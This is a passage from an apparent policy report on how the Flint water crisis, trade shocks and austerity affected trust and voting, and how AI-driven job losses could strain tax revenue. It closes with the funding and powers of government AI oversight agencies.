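None of the criminal cases went to trial. Seven officials pleaded no contest to misdemeanors in a first round of prosecutions, but new prosecutors dropped the remaining charges in 2019 and started again. In January 2021 they announced charges against nine people, including Snyder and two former emergency managers. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the single judge who had issued the indictments had no power to issue them, and the last appeal failed in October 2023.

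## How service cuts and takeovers affected trust and voting

In 2019, four years after Flint stopped using river water, researchers asked 331 residents whether they were likely to trust the government to prevent similar problems in the future. Only 48 agreed. Trust, participation and support for parties that attack existing institutions can change separately, so low trust alone does not show that residents have given up on government. Trust here means residents' belief that officials are honest and competent, and participation covers voting, protesting, attending meetings and suing. A resident who distrusts officials might stop voting, organize a protest or switch parties, and each response has different consequences for a government trying to carry out its decisions.

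### Participation during takeovers

*When Democracy Disappears* (Seamster 2018) uses 44 interviews, observation and archives to study the state takeover of Benton Harbor, a small, majority-Black city in southwestern Michigan. Seamster argues that the takeover left a White elite governing the city without having to win elections, although the state presented its emergency manager as neutral. Seamster estimates that Michigan's emergency manager law took local self-government away from half of the state's Black residents and 2 percent of its White residents.

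e-flux's *Resisting Emergency Management* (2019) gives more exact figures for the years from 2008 to 2013. At some point in that period, 51 percent of Michigan's African Americans and 2.4 percent of its White residents lived under an emergency manager, a ratio of about 21 to 1. Most of these African Americans lived in Detroit, so the figure depends heavily on the state's decision to take over that one city. Residents could still vote for governor and president, and for local officials who had lost most of their power.

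Kirkpatrick and Breznau (2015), in *The (Non)Politics of Urban Crisis Management in Michigan*, used the state's own fiscal scores to test whether financial distress, rather than racial bias, could explain the gap. The scores explained much of where the state intervened, but the size of the Black population still predicted intervention after they controlled for the scores.

In Flint, an emergency manager temporarily suspended public comment at council meetings and abolished the ombudsman's office and the citizens' advisory boards, according to a brief by the political scientist Ashley Nickels in The Society Pages. Residents lost their usual ways of reaching decision-makers. But Nickels found that opponents of the takeover stayed politically active. They helped organize the petition that led to the 2012 referendum, and local activists helped expose the city's water problems.

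Political bargaining continued in Flint after the takeover, but the takeover changed who could take part. In a review of Nickels's 2019 book, *Power, Participation, and Protest in Flint, Michigan*, Eikenberry (2021) explains that powerful local organizations, among them the C. S. Mott Foundation and the chamber of commerce, influenced what the emergency manager set out to do.

Nickels, Clark and Wood (2019), in *Scholars Exchange*, compared Flint with Camden, New Jersey, whose takeover ended in 2010. Camden's takeover came with state money for economic development, much of it tied to the city's universities and hospitals. Grassroots groups there resisted at first but eventually accepted the new arrangements. Flint got no such money, so opponents of the takeover there had little reason to cooperate. They relied on protests and lawsuits, and were already organized when the water crisis came.

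In a published reply, Seamster suspected that the water crisis did more than the activists to break up the alliance between Flint's nonprofits and its managers, since no foundation would want to share the blame for it. Nickels and colleagues answered that activists had drawn attention to the water in the first place. With only one such crisis to study, it is hard to tell whether the crisis or the activism mattered more.

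These case studies describe how people took part but don't measure how many did. Researchers who interview activists and officials could easily miss a fall in turnout among residents who never joined a group. Nickels's brief itself lists withdrawal, along with anger and distrust, among the effects of takeovers.

### Trust in Flint after the water crisis

*Prevalence of Depression and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Flint, Michigan* (Reuben, Moreland and colleagues, 2022) reports the most representative of the surveys. The researchers wrote to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses in the city and received answers from 1,970 adults, nearly all before the COVID-19 pandemic. About 66 percent reported little or no confidence in what officials told them about the safety of their water, both at the start of the crisis and five years later. The response rate was only 28 percent, and respondents had to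 remember how they had felt in 2014. The researchers weighted the answers to match Flint's population, but weighting cannot correct the result if distrustful people were less willing to respond.

*Forming a Critical Race Theory of Environmental Disaster* (Ezell and Chase, 2022) reports on the 331 residents mentioned above. Interviewers approached people at nine public places, including libraries, a bus station and a laundromat, so the sample was not random. About 73 percent disagreed that they were likely to trust the government on such problems in the future.

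Most were also dissatisfied with how each level of government had handled the water: 76 percent with the state, 68 percent with the federal government and 66 percent with the city. Dissatisfaction with the city was only slightly lower than with the state, even though Flint's elected officials had not chosen the river and the council had voted to stop using it. Some of the dissatisfaction with the city may concern what it did after it regained control.

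Among Black respondents, 58 percent believed that officials had meant to harm residents, compared with 27 percent of White respondents. But similar shares of the two groups, 75 and 71 percent, were unlikely to trust the government in the future. Many White residents therefore distrusted the government without believing that it had acted with malice, apparently because they thought it was incompetent and indifferent.

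Michigan State University polled nearly 1,000 people across the state between December 2015 and March 2016, when the crisis was in the national news, and found a different pattern from the one in Flint. The share who rated Governor Snyder's performance as poor rose from 21 to 44 percent, but trust in state government went up slightly (Michigan Public, 2016). People who did not have to drink Flint's water seem to have blamed the governor without losing faith in state government.

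None of the Flint surveys measured trust before 2014, so they cannot show how much of the distrust came from the water. *Characteristics of Participants Who Consented to Share Data*, a study of a Flint health registry, attributes the distrust to decades of disinvestment and to the state-appointed managers, and says regulators made it worse by disregarding complaints. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Some attitudes also improved. Reuben and colleagues cite surveys from 2016 to 2018 in which fewer residents each year said decision-makers had overlooked them.

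### Chinese imports and American elections

Flint's surveys had no questions about whether distrust changed people's votes. The growth in Chinese imports allows a better test, because it affected hundreds of local economies to different degrees. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used the method of the earlier studies of jobs and local budgets to study changes in voting.

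The table compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its t-value is about 2 or more, or about -2 or less.

| Outcome | Effect of higher exposure | t-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000 to 2008 | +0.9 points | 1.87 |
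| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000 to 2016 | +1.0 points | 1.90 |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002 to 2016 | No clear effect | – |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins the House seat, 2002 to 2016 | +13 points | 1.72 |
| Same, for a liberal Democrat, only in counties without a non-Hispanic White majority | +21.5 points | 2.74 |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004 to 2012 | +5 points | 2.00 |

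The effect on presidential votes was small, though one percentage point can decide a close election. The effect on who won House seats was much larger, even though the Republican share of the House vote did not clearly change. Autor and colleagues explain this by showing that Republicans won more races narrowly and fewer by large margins. Conservative Republicans gained seats, mostly from moderate Democrats.

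The same economic shock also made counties with a non-Hispanic White majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans and other counties more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Donations from left-wing donors also grew more in exposed districts. These results suggest that voters moved away from the political center in both directions, not only to the right. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data by race makes false positives more likely, and they describe their overall evidence as "strong though not definitive".

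They also found that import competition raised turnout, so the job losses did not cause a general retreat from voting, even if they reduced trust. Exposure had no clear effect on how many households watched cable news, which suggests that people did not follow the news less.

### Benefit cuts and the Brexit vote

The strongest evidence on government cuts comes from Britain. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer (2019) studied the welfare cuts that began in 2010 and the rise of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union. Earlier researchers had estimated each district's loss from the cuts, which averaged about £440 a year per working-age adult and ranged from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town where many people received benefits.

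Fetzer compared changes in UKIP's vote in elections since 2000 between districts that lost more to the cuts and those that lost less. Researchers used the same method, difference-in-differences, to evaluate Michigan's takeovers. The cuts raised UKIP's share of the vote by between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points, according to Fetzer's summary of the paper. Districts that voted for UKIP also tended to vote to leave, and Fetzer used this link to calculate that support for Leave would have been at least 6 points lower without austerity. Leave won with 51.9 percent, so a 6-point fall would have reversed the result.

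Fetzer acknowledges that the calculation from UKIP votes to Leave votes is rough. The districts that lost most from the cuts also had the most people on benefits, often because they had lost industries decades earlier. If something else, such as growing concern about immigration, drew these places to UKIP after 2010, the method would wrongly attribute that effect to the cuts.

Surveys that followed the same people over several years provide a better test, and they show changes in both trust and voting among those people. One reform, which critics called the bedroom tax, reduced housing benefit for social housing tenants who had a spare room. Affected households fell behind on their rent and became more supportive of UKIP, which promised to overturn the existing order. More generally, people who lost benefits became more likely to say that officials did not care, that they had no say in what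 the government did and that their vote would make no difference.

An early abstract of Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* said that exposure to austerity and support for UKIP were "strongly and causally associated", but the published version reports only "a significant association". Pension spending rose, but welfare spending per person fell by about 16 percent, and district governments cut their spending per person by an average of 23 percent in real terms between 2010 and 2015, with the deepest cuts in the poorest areas. Critics' objection that there was no austerity is therefore weak. *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019) describes an email from a financial analyst who made this objection and asked for a retraction.

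### Lost jobs or lost services

Autor and colleagues measured the total political effect of Chinese imports, which includes everything that the imports did to a place:

total effect = direct effect of lost jobs and income + effect of the service cuts that followed

They cannot separate the two parts in their estimates, but they suggest that the second may matter because falling tax revenue makes groups compete for what the government still provides. White voters might then see conservative Republicans as defending their share, and minority voters might see liberal Democrats the same way. But Feler and Senses found that local spending fell by only about 1 percent for a similar difference in exposure, while household income and home values fell by more. Service cuts that small are unlikely to explain most of the shift in voting.

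Fetzer's results show that government cuts can have a political effect without new job losses. But these were cuts to benefits, which reduce household income directly, much as a lost job does. The results do not cover the closure of libraries or clinics.

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of service cuts. From 2010, Italy required municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents to run basic services jointly, which left many people with less access to them. *Geographies of Discontent* (2024), by the political scientist Simone Cremaschi and three coauthors, found that the far right gained votes in the affected municipalities compared with larger, exempt ones. Job losses are an unlikely explanation, because factory closures do not depend on whether a town falls just above or below 5,000 residents. Residents of the affected towns also became more worried about immigration,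 and far-right parties increasingly blamed immigrants for poor services. The loss of services may therefore have changed many votes only once a party offered an explanation for it.

Cuts to benefits or services can apparently move voters even without a new wave of layoffs. It is less clear whether layoffs would move voters if the government fully protected services and incomes. Researchers could test this by comparing American towns that lost similar numbers of jobs but received different amounts of aid from their state governments. Feler and Senses found such differences, because aid fell where the rest of the state was also losing jobs. If voters shifted just as much in towns that kept their aid as in towns that lost it, protecting services would do little to prevent a political reaction.

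The British and American results also depend on which parties voters could choose from. UKIP was a small party outside the government, so angry voters could vote for it without supporting anyone responsible for the cuts. American voters mostly had to choose between two established parties, and the change appeared largely in which kind of Republican or Democrat won. The difference between UKIP's gain of up to 12 points and the Republicans' gain of 1 point is therefore a poor measure of which shock made people angrier.

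### How distrust could weaken a government further

Governments rely on people to follow safety advice, and Flint has the clearest evidence that distrust interferes with this. By April 2019, half of the residents in one survey still did not use the city's drinking water, according to ABC News' *5 years after water crisis, Flint battles mistrust* (2019). The head of the state's drinking water program told ABC News that every test showed the system was "doing very well". Marc Edwards, the engineer who had helped expose the lead, told Nonprofit Quarterly that filtered tap water in Flint was at least as safe as tap water in other American cities. He expected that some residents would never drink it again and would not call them unreasonable.

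Many of the more than 2,000 Flint residents surveyed in December 2017 deeply distrusted the tap water and were not confident about using filters, but they were still trying to follow official guidelines for protecting children and the elderly. Worth-Nelson described the survey in a local magazine. Flint Neighborhoods United's *From Crisis to Recovery* (2018), which appears to report the same survey, says it went to people who relied on bottled-water services, so respondents were probably warier than most residents.

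After what happened in Flint, people have good reason to follow warnings but doubt reassurances, since believing a false reassurance may mean drinking lead, while believing a false warning means buying bottled water they don't need. A regulator that has given false reassurance may therefore still be able to persuade people to stop using something, but find it much harder to persuade them to start again. As a result, Flint could not get the full benefit of the money it had to spend on making its water safe.

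Evidence from the pandemic is consistent with this but weaker. *Trust and distrust in low‐income Michigan residents during the early COVID‐19 pandemic* cites research in which people with more trust in politicians and health agencies were more likely to follow health measures. Political beliefs also affected compliance and could explain part of that link.

The effect of distrust on tax compliance is mostly assumed. Detroit's low collection rates are weak evidence for it, because many owners had lost their incomes or faced outdated assessments, and the rates do not show how many could have paid but refused. If distrust lowered the share of tax bills that owners pay from 90 to 85 percent, for example, revenue would fall by 5.6 percent.

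Distrust might also make it harder to hire and keep good staff, since few people want to work for an agency their neighbors distrust. The cities in this history lost skilled employees, but pay cuts like Yubari's are a simpler explanation.

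## AI, jobs and the tax base

Nearly a quarter of Detroit's workers were unemployed three years before the city filed for bankruptcy. The US unemployment rate in November 2026 was 4.0 percent. If AI is going to reduce national revenue the way the car industry's decline reduced Detroit's, the process has barely begun. Economists can still estimate how much revenue a government would lose if that happened, because they know which taxes depend on wages.

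### Jobs in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 86,000 (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell, as the labor force shrank by 178,000. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which the economist Dean Baker thinks is enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is close to zero. The November jobs report also lowered earlier estimates of job gains (Sellers, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). AI need not be the cause, since high interest rates and inflation also discourage hiring (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

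The investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, an average of nearly 5,000 a month. Only about 1,200 of them came in October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Goldman sees the most damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, so even 5,000 would hardly show in national figures.

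Goldman Sachs's count of AI-linked layoffs is also hard to interpret. Faisal (2026) notes in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that Goldman has not shown how it arrives at the number. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may replace workers with AI without saying so. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman also credits data centers with 319,000 construction jobs. That is more than the number of layoffs, but many of these jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and few graphic designers can quickly become electricians.

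The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Faisal describes an August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would have been without AI. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the researchers predicted employment without AI, and technology companies had other reasons to hire fewer beginners after their pandemic hiring boom.

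Governments could easily overlook the tax revenue lost when employers stop hiring graduates, because there is no layoff to announce and people at the start of their careers pay little tax. The loss would grow later if those who start late or in worse jobs earn less for years.

Larger job losses may not come until a recession. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

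Automation layoffs would hurt public budgets most during a recession. State and local income tax revenue fell steeply in 2009 because of the recession. If companies made several years' worth of automation layoffs at once during a future recession, revenue would fall for two reasons in the same year, and US states and cities would still have to balance their budgets.

### How much federal revenue depends on wages

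Taxes on labor supply about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the share at about three-quarters. RAND's full report on the subject, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh 2026), gives 84 percent, but this is the combined share of individual income taxes and payroll taxes. It overstates how much revenue depends on work because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, interest and gains from selling shares.

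RAND's brief estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, which is at most 1 percent a year if spread evenly. But the brief projects the largest losses among highly paid workers, such as lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. Because the US income tax takes a larger share of high incomes, the government loses more revenue for each dollar of wages these workers lose than for each dollar a cashier loses. A national government could therefore lose a lot of revenue even if most people kept their jobs.

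The effect on tax revenue depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on how companies price AI, and RAND combines these two conditions into four scenarios. If a few companies control the best systems, they can charge almost as much as the workers used to cost, and most of the lost wages become profit. If many companies offer similar systems, competition pushes prices down toward the cost of running the systems, and customers get the savings.

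An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose AI takes over work that companies paid $100 million in wages for, and the AI costs almost nothing to run. The government taxes wages at 40 percent and profits at 20 percent. Once jobs and prices have settled, tax revenue changes as follows.

| Price of AI | Workers find new jobs at the same pay | Workers find no new jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monopoly price | +$20 million | −$20 million |
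| Close to cost | No change | −$40 million |

If AI companies charge monopoly prices and displaced workers find no new jobs, the government loses $40 million in wage taxes and gains $20 million in profit taxes. If AI is cheap, there is no new profit to tax. In the best case, the workers produce something else and the AI companies' profits add to the tax base.

Price and Suresh used a much more detailed model of federal taxes to simulate both the displacement of 10 percent of the workforce and a hypothetical economy in which AI does all the work. They found that higher corporate profits would not make up for the lost taxes on labor unless Congress roughly doubled corporate tax rates. Even if displaced workers found jobs with similar pay, the temporary loss of revenue would be equivalent to that in a recession.

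Cheap AI could reduce tax revenue by more than the table shows. Companies that use it could undercut existing businesses, whose taxable profits would then shrink too. If prices fell across the economy, tax revenue in dollars could fall even if the country produced as much as before. The government would pay less for what it buys but would still owe the same debt, much as Detroit still owed its pensions after losing taxpayers.

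RAND's estimates describe what would happen if AI displaced a given share of workers, so they are not forecasts. They also leave open how much richer the country would become, which greatly affects whether it could pay its bills.

### How a growing economy can have a growing deficit

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model an economy in which automation raises both output and wages and nobody is unemployed. Even under these favorable conditions, it can increase the deficit. They start with a budget identity, in which every amount is a share of value added, the total value an economy produces:

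deficit = E − t_L × L − t_K × (1 − L) − t_C × (1 − E) − other items

E is spending on public services, such as schools and hospitals. L is the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, and the remaining 1 − L goes to owners of capital. The tax rates are t_L on labor, t_K on capital and t_C on private consumption. The deficit leaves out interest on the government's debt.

Suppose the government taxes labor income at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and labor's share of value added falls from 60 to 55 percent. Revenue from these taxes falls from 32 percent of value added (0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) to 31 percent (0.4 × 55 + 0.2 × 45). If spending and other revenue keep their shares of the economy, the deficit rises by one percentage point of value added. In general, it rises by the fall in the labor share multiplied by the gap between the two tax rates.

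Automation can also make services that need a lot of labor, including many public services, more expensive relative to other things. A company that automates can pay its remaining workers more, and hospitals must then raise nurses' pay to keep them, even though a nurse cannot care for many more patients than before. The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s.

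Bastani and colleagues calibrated the model with 2023 data from the European Union, where governments tax labor at about 37 percent and capital at about 20 percent. They assumed that automating a task initially cuts its cost by 20 percent. In their main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. They calculated one result assuming that governments expand public services as much as people want as incomes rise, and another assuming that governments keep the quantity of services unchanged.

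| More tasks automated, private / public (points) | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / 0.5 | +0.17 | −0.31 |
| 5 / 2.5 (main scenario) | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| 5 / 5 | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| 10 / 5 | +1.77 | −3.11 |

In the main scenario, output grows by 12 percent when services follow demand, but the deficit still rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added. That is about two-thirds of the increase in age-related spending that the European Commission expects between 2022 and 2070. Nearly all of the rise in the deficit comes from the lower labor share. The cost disease adds less than a tenth of a point, so governments could not avoid the problem just by automating their own services as quickly as companies do.

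If services stay fixed, the deficit falls by 1.54 points because spending on them becomes a smaller share of a larger economy. Few voters would accept that for long, since it means no extra teachers or hospital treatment while private consumption rises quickly. But the choice is less stark than the table implies, because in the main scenario services could grow by 7.3 percent without raising the deficit, compared with the 11.3 percent people would want. A government that met two-thirds of the extra demand would keep the deficit close to unchanged.

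It is unclear how soon this might happen. In many countries the labor share has fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades. At that pace a five-point fall would take 25 to 50 years, though AI may speed it up. The model leaves out unemployment and assumes that cash benefits grow in line with the economy. If governments paid more to displaced workers, deficits would be higher than in the table. If pensions and other benefits instead rose only with prices or wages, they would shrink enough as a share of the economy to offset the entire increase in the deficit.

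The gap between tax rates is about 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg and 29 in Slovakia. Deficits rise more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the top US federal tax rates of 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. These rates can overstate the gap between taxes on wages and taxes on capital, because a shareholder sometimes pays two taxes on the same profit. If a company pays 21 percent and its owner then pays 23.8 percent on what is left, the total is about 40 percent, more than the top rate on wages. The gap exists mainly because many owners avoid or postpone the second tax. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of the country's capital, and other owners can delay the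 tax by not selling.

### Whether growth would pay

Economic growth could offset the lost revenue. In the example with tax rates of 40 and 20 percent, revenue fell from 32 to 31 percent of value added. An economy that grew by a little over 3 percent during the change would collect as much money as before.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists writing for the AI developer Anthropic, set out three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and annual growth reaches 15 percent. Labor's share of income drops from 60 to about 45 percent, but output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that 45 percent of this larger total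 is almost exactly what workers would have earned without AI.

With a 40 percent tax on labor income and a 20 percent tax on capital income, a government in that scenario would collect about 20 percent more than it would have without AI. Labor taxes would bring in the same amount, and capital taxes would bring in about four-fifths more. Because output would be 32 percent higher, revenue would fall from 32 to 29 percent of output. The government could afford everything it provides today but could not expand its services as fast as the economy grew. Even with total wages unchanged, pay might shift greatly between workers, with some earning far more and others having no job.

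The think tank ITIF (2026), which wants companies to adopt AI faster, expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier technological changes. It therefore does not expect the labor share to fall far enough to erode the tax base, and it opposes changing the tax system in advance. The places hit by Chinese imports did eventually regain jobs, which supports part of this argument, but a government would have to finance the decade or more before they returned.

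Estimates of the extra revenue vary with how fast AI raises productivity. Reason (2026) calculates that one additional percentage point of productivity growth a year would bring in $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. The 2036 figure is about a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit Reason projects for that year under current policies. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that Yale researchers found fast productivity growth without mass unemployment would stop federal debt from growing as a share of the economy. If many people lost their jobs and the government helped those who could not find work, the budget would still improve, but by less.

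In a paper on an even more severe case, Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his coauthors assumed that workers lose jobs permanently and that almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Federal debt still ended up 49 percentage points below their baseline, at about 126 percent of GDP, according to Columbia Gorge News. Elmendorf warned against reading this as good news, because the result holds only "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions". He expects the government to act and thinks it should.

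In most of these models, AI would increase revenue if it made the economy grow quickly. Their deficit projections differ because they rest on different assumptions about spending, which is a political choice. The least favorable case is an AI that is good enough to replace workers but adds little to output, for example by doing a call center's work slightly more cheaply. The labor share would fall with little growth to compensate, so this kind of AI might strain public budgets more than a transformative one.

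### Taxing consumption, profits or AI itself

A government that expects wages to shrink could tax something else. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the problem into two stages.

In the first stage, AI displaces workers, but people still own the machines and buy what they produce. Taxes on labor become less useful because they can never raise more than labor's share of national income. If workers received only 5 percent of national income, even a 100 percent tax on their earnings would raise just that 5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood suggest relying mainly on consumption taxes, since people spend money whether it comes from a salary or from shares. Most rich countries already tax consumption through a value-added tax, but the US federal government would have to create one.

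In the second stage, AI systems run largely on their own and use a growing share of what the economy produces to expand themselves, for example by building data centers and power plants. People's consumption becomes a small part of the economy, so taxing it no longer raises enough revenue. The government has to tax the AI systems, and Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a resource that grows.

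Suppose the AI systems are worth $100 billion and grow by 10 percent a year if left alone. A government that takes 10 percent each year gets $10 billion a year forever, and the systems never grow. If it takes 5 percent, it gets $5 billion in the first year, but the systems grow by about 5 percent a year, and after 15 years the tax brings in more than $10 billion a year. The best rate depends on how much people value money now compared with money later, and people who have just lost their jobs may not want to wait 15 years.

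Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish normal returns, the minimum investors need to make an investment worthwhile, from economic rents, which are any returns above that. If a company would build a data center for a return of 10 percent but earns 40 percent because it has no competitors, the government can tax the extra 30 points without stopping the project. A tax on rents would suit RAND's scenarios with monopoly prices, where rents would be large. Tax officials would struggle to measure rents, though, because part of today's profit may be the reward for years of risky research.

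Several proposals would tax AI directly. One is a token tax, which would charge for each token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. The tax would be fairly easy to collect because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. It would also be more useful than a corporate tax if AI is cheap, because it would raise money even if competition left no profits.

The weakness of a per-token tax on AI is that it discourages every use equally. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions would pay the same rate as a company that uses one to replace its staff. A fixed charge also grows relative to the price as AI gets cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 50 percent to a price of $2 but 500 percent to a price of 20 cents. Companies could respond by packing more text into each token, or by running a downloaded model on their own computers, where no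 one bills them for tokens. Because the tax would fall on a business cost, it would raise the prices of some products repeatedly as companies bought from one another.

In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Reuven Avi-Yonah and Bogenschneider, at Texas A&M, think raising existing corporate taxes may be the easier way to recover lost revenue. Bogenschneider adds that governments would lose sales and property tax as well as income tax, because AI does not pay them as people do. Bastani, also quoted there, doubts that a country could raise taxes on capital enough by itself, because investors would move their money elsewhere. He does not expect governments to coordinate, but Bogenschneider thinks they do not need to.

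Each may be right about a different kind of capital. A company cannot easily move a finished data center, but it can assign its patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Price and Suresh recommend ending this practice. In Besley and Persson's terms, taxing AI profits would require new fiscal capacity. Governments usually take years to build such capacity, so they would be wise to start before they need it.

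### US states and cities

AI may move taxable income from one place to another, which national estimates don't show. Suppose a law firm in a US state with a 5 percent income tax uses AI to replace junior lawyers who earned a total of $10 million a year. The state loses $500,000 a year in tax. If the firm's partners keep the savings and live there, the state gets most of this back. If the firm instead pays the $10 million to an AI company across the country, another state may be able to tax the company's profit. The federal government can tax the income in either case.

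The damage could fall on places that did well after their factories closed. Lawyers, analysts, developers and financial professionals cluster in big cities, where they pay taxes and help support restaurants, offices and transit. Chinese imports did little harm to cities like these. According to an interview published by Harvard GSAS, economists underestimated how much those imports would hurt particular communities. AI could do unexpected harm to a different set.

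US states and cities have fewer ways to respond than the federal government because their borrowing is limited. Data centers offer a new source of property tax, unless governments waive the tax to attract them. They need few permanent workers, so a town could come to depend on one for much of its budget without getting many jobs, whereas Lackawanna's dependence on Bethlehem Steel brought it thousands.

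California is the clearest case of a US state relying on the AI industry. In November 2025 its Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, found that enthusiasm for AI had raised stock prices and technology workers' pay, which in turn raised income tax revenue. The office still forecast a deficit of almost $18 billion for the 2026–27 budget year and about $35 billion annually after that, because spending was growing faster than revenue and constitutional formulas committed much of the extra revenue to schools and reserves.

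This revenue depends on a small number of rich people and companies, and some of them can leave. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg had told Meta's directors he might move out of California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions. Officials in Gary had a similar fear of driving U.S. Steel away, although moving a steel mill is much harder than moving to another state.

Unlike most other US states, California risks losing more tax revenue if investors lose faith in AI than if AI succeeds. If AI succeeds, the state may collect less tax on software developers' wages but more on the industry's profits and share gains. If investors lose faith, revenue from all three would fall.

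### How nations differ from cities

When a factory closed in Flint, the city lost its output as well as its wages, so it had less to tax in any form. AI that replaces workers normally maintains or increases output, so someone in the economy still receives the income. A national government can try to tax that person, whereas Detroit could not tax the owners of factories in other states.

A nation can also borrow through several bad years or, if it has its own currency, create money. The risk of inflation would be smallest in RAND's scenarios with cheap AI, where prices would be falling. Price and Suresh therefore suggest that the government use monetary or fiscal policy to keep total spending from shrinking, but cautiously, to avoid adding to its debt.

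These advantages vary by country. The model of Bastani and colleagues predicts some of the largest increases in deficits for Slovakia and Greece, which use the euro and so cannot issue their own money. The United States can issue its own, but AI's costs would add to its already large deficits. Its debt and its promises to retirees are legacy costs, much like Detroit's. It can postpone the consequences for much longer than Detroit could, but lenders may demand higher interest in the meantime.

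Ownership may matter even more than currency. Bastani and colleagues also considered a case in which foreigners supply all the new capital that automation requires. The profits then leave the country, so its government cannot tax the spending they would have paid for and, depending on the tax rules, may be unable to tax the profits either. The deficit rises even if public services stay fixed, whereas it would otherwise fall by 1.54 points under that assumption. A country that buys its AI from abroad would have more workers to support while the income that replaced their wages went to people taxed by another government, which is close to what happened to Detroit.

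## Governments' capacity to oversee AI while jobs are being lost

A government could lose a lot of tax revenue and still afford AI oversight, because the agencies that do it cost very little. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, gets £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). British public spending is about £1.4 trillion, so closing the institute would save £1 in every £17,500. A city that loses a quarter of its revenue has to cut large services such as policing, but a national government could keep funding an agency this small with almost no effect on its budget.

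Job losses could still weaken oversight by changing what politicians want to spend money on, whom they are afraid to offend and which level of government is in charge.

### The main agencies and their powers

The AI Security Institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff and an older budget figure of £66 million. Leading developers let the institute test models before release, but it cannot require them to. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute is not a regulator and lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release. According to Westminster Brief, a minister answering a similar complaint in Parliament said that many existing rules apply wherever someone uses AI. Those rules cover a bank that uses a model to approve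 loans, but not the company that trains the model.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to U.S. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI also relies on agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the evidence uses the old name.

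| Agency | Money and staff | Power over AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66–80 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | None |
| US CAISI | $10 million a year from Congress | None |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million to start in 2024, more than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand documents and test models. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |
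| California attorney general | No separate AI agency | Can seek up to $1 million per violation of a 2025 law on safety plans and incident reports |
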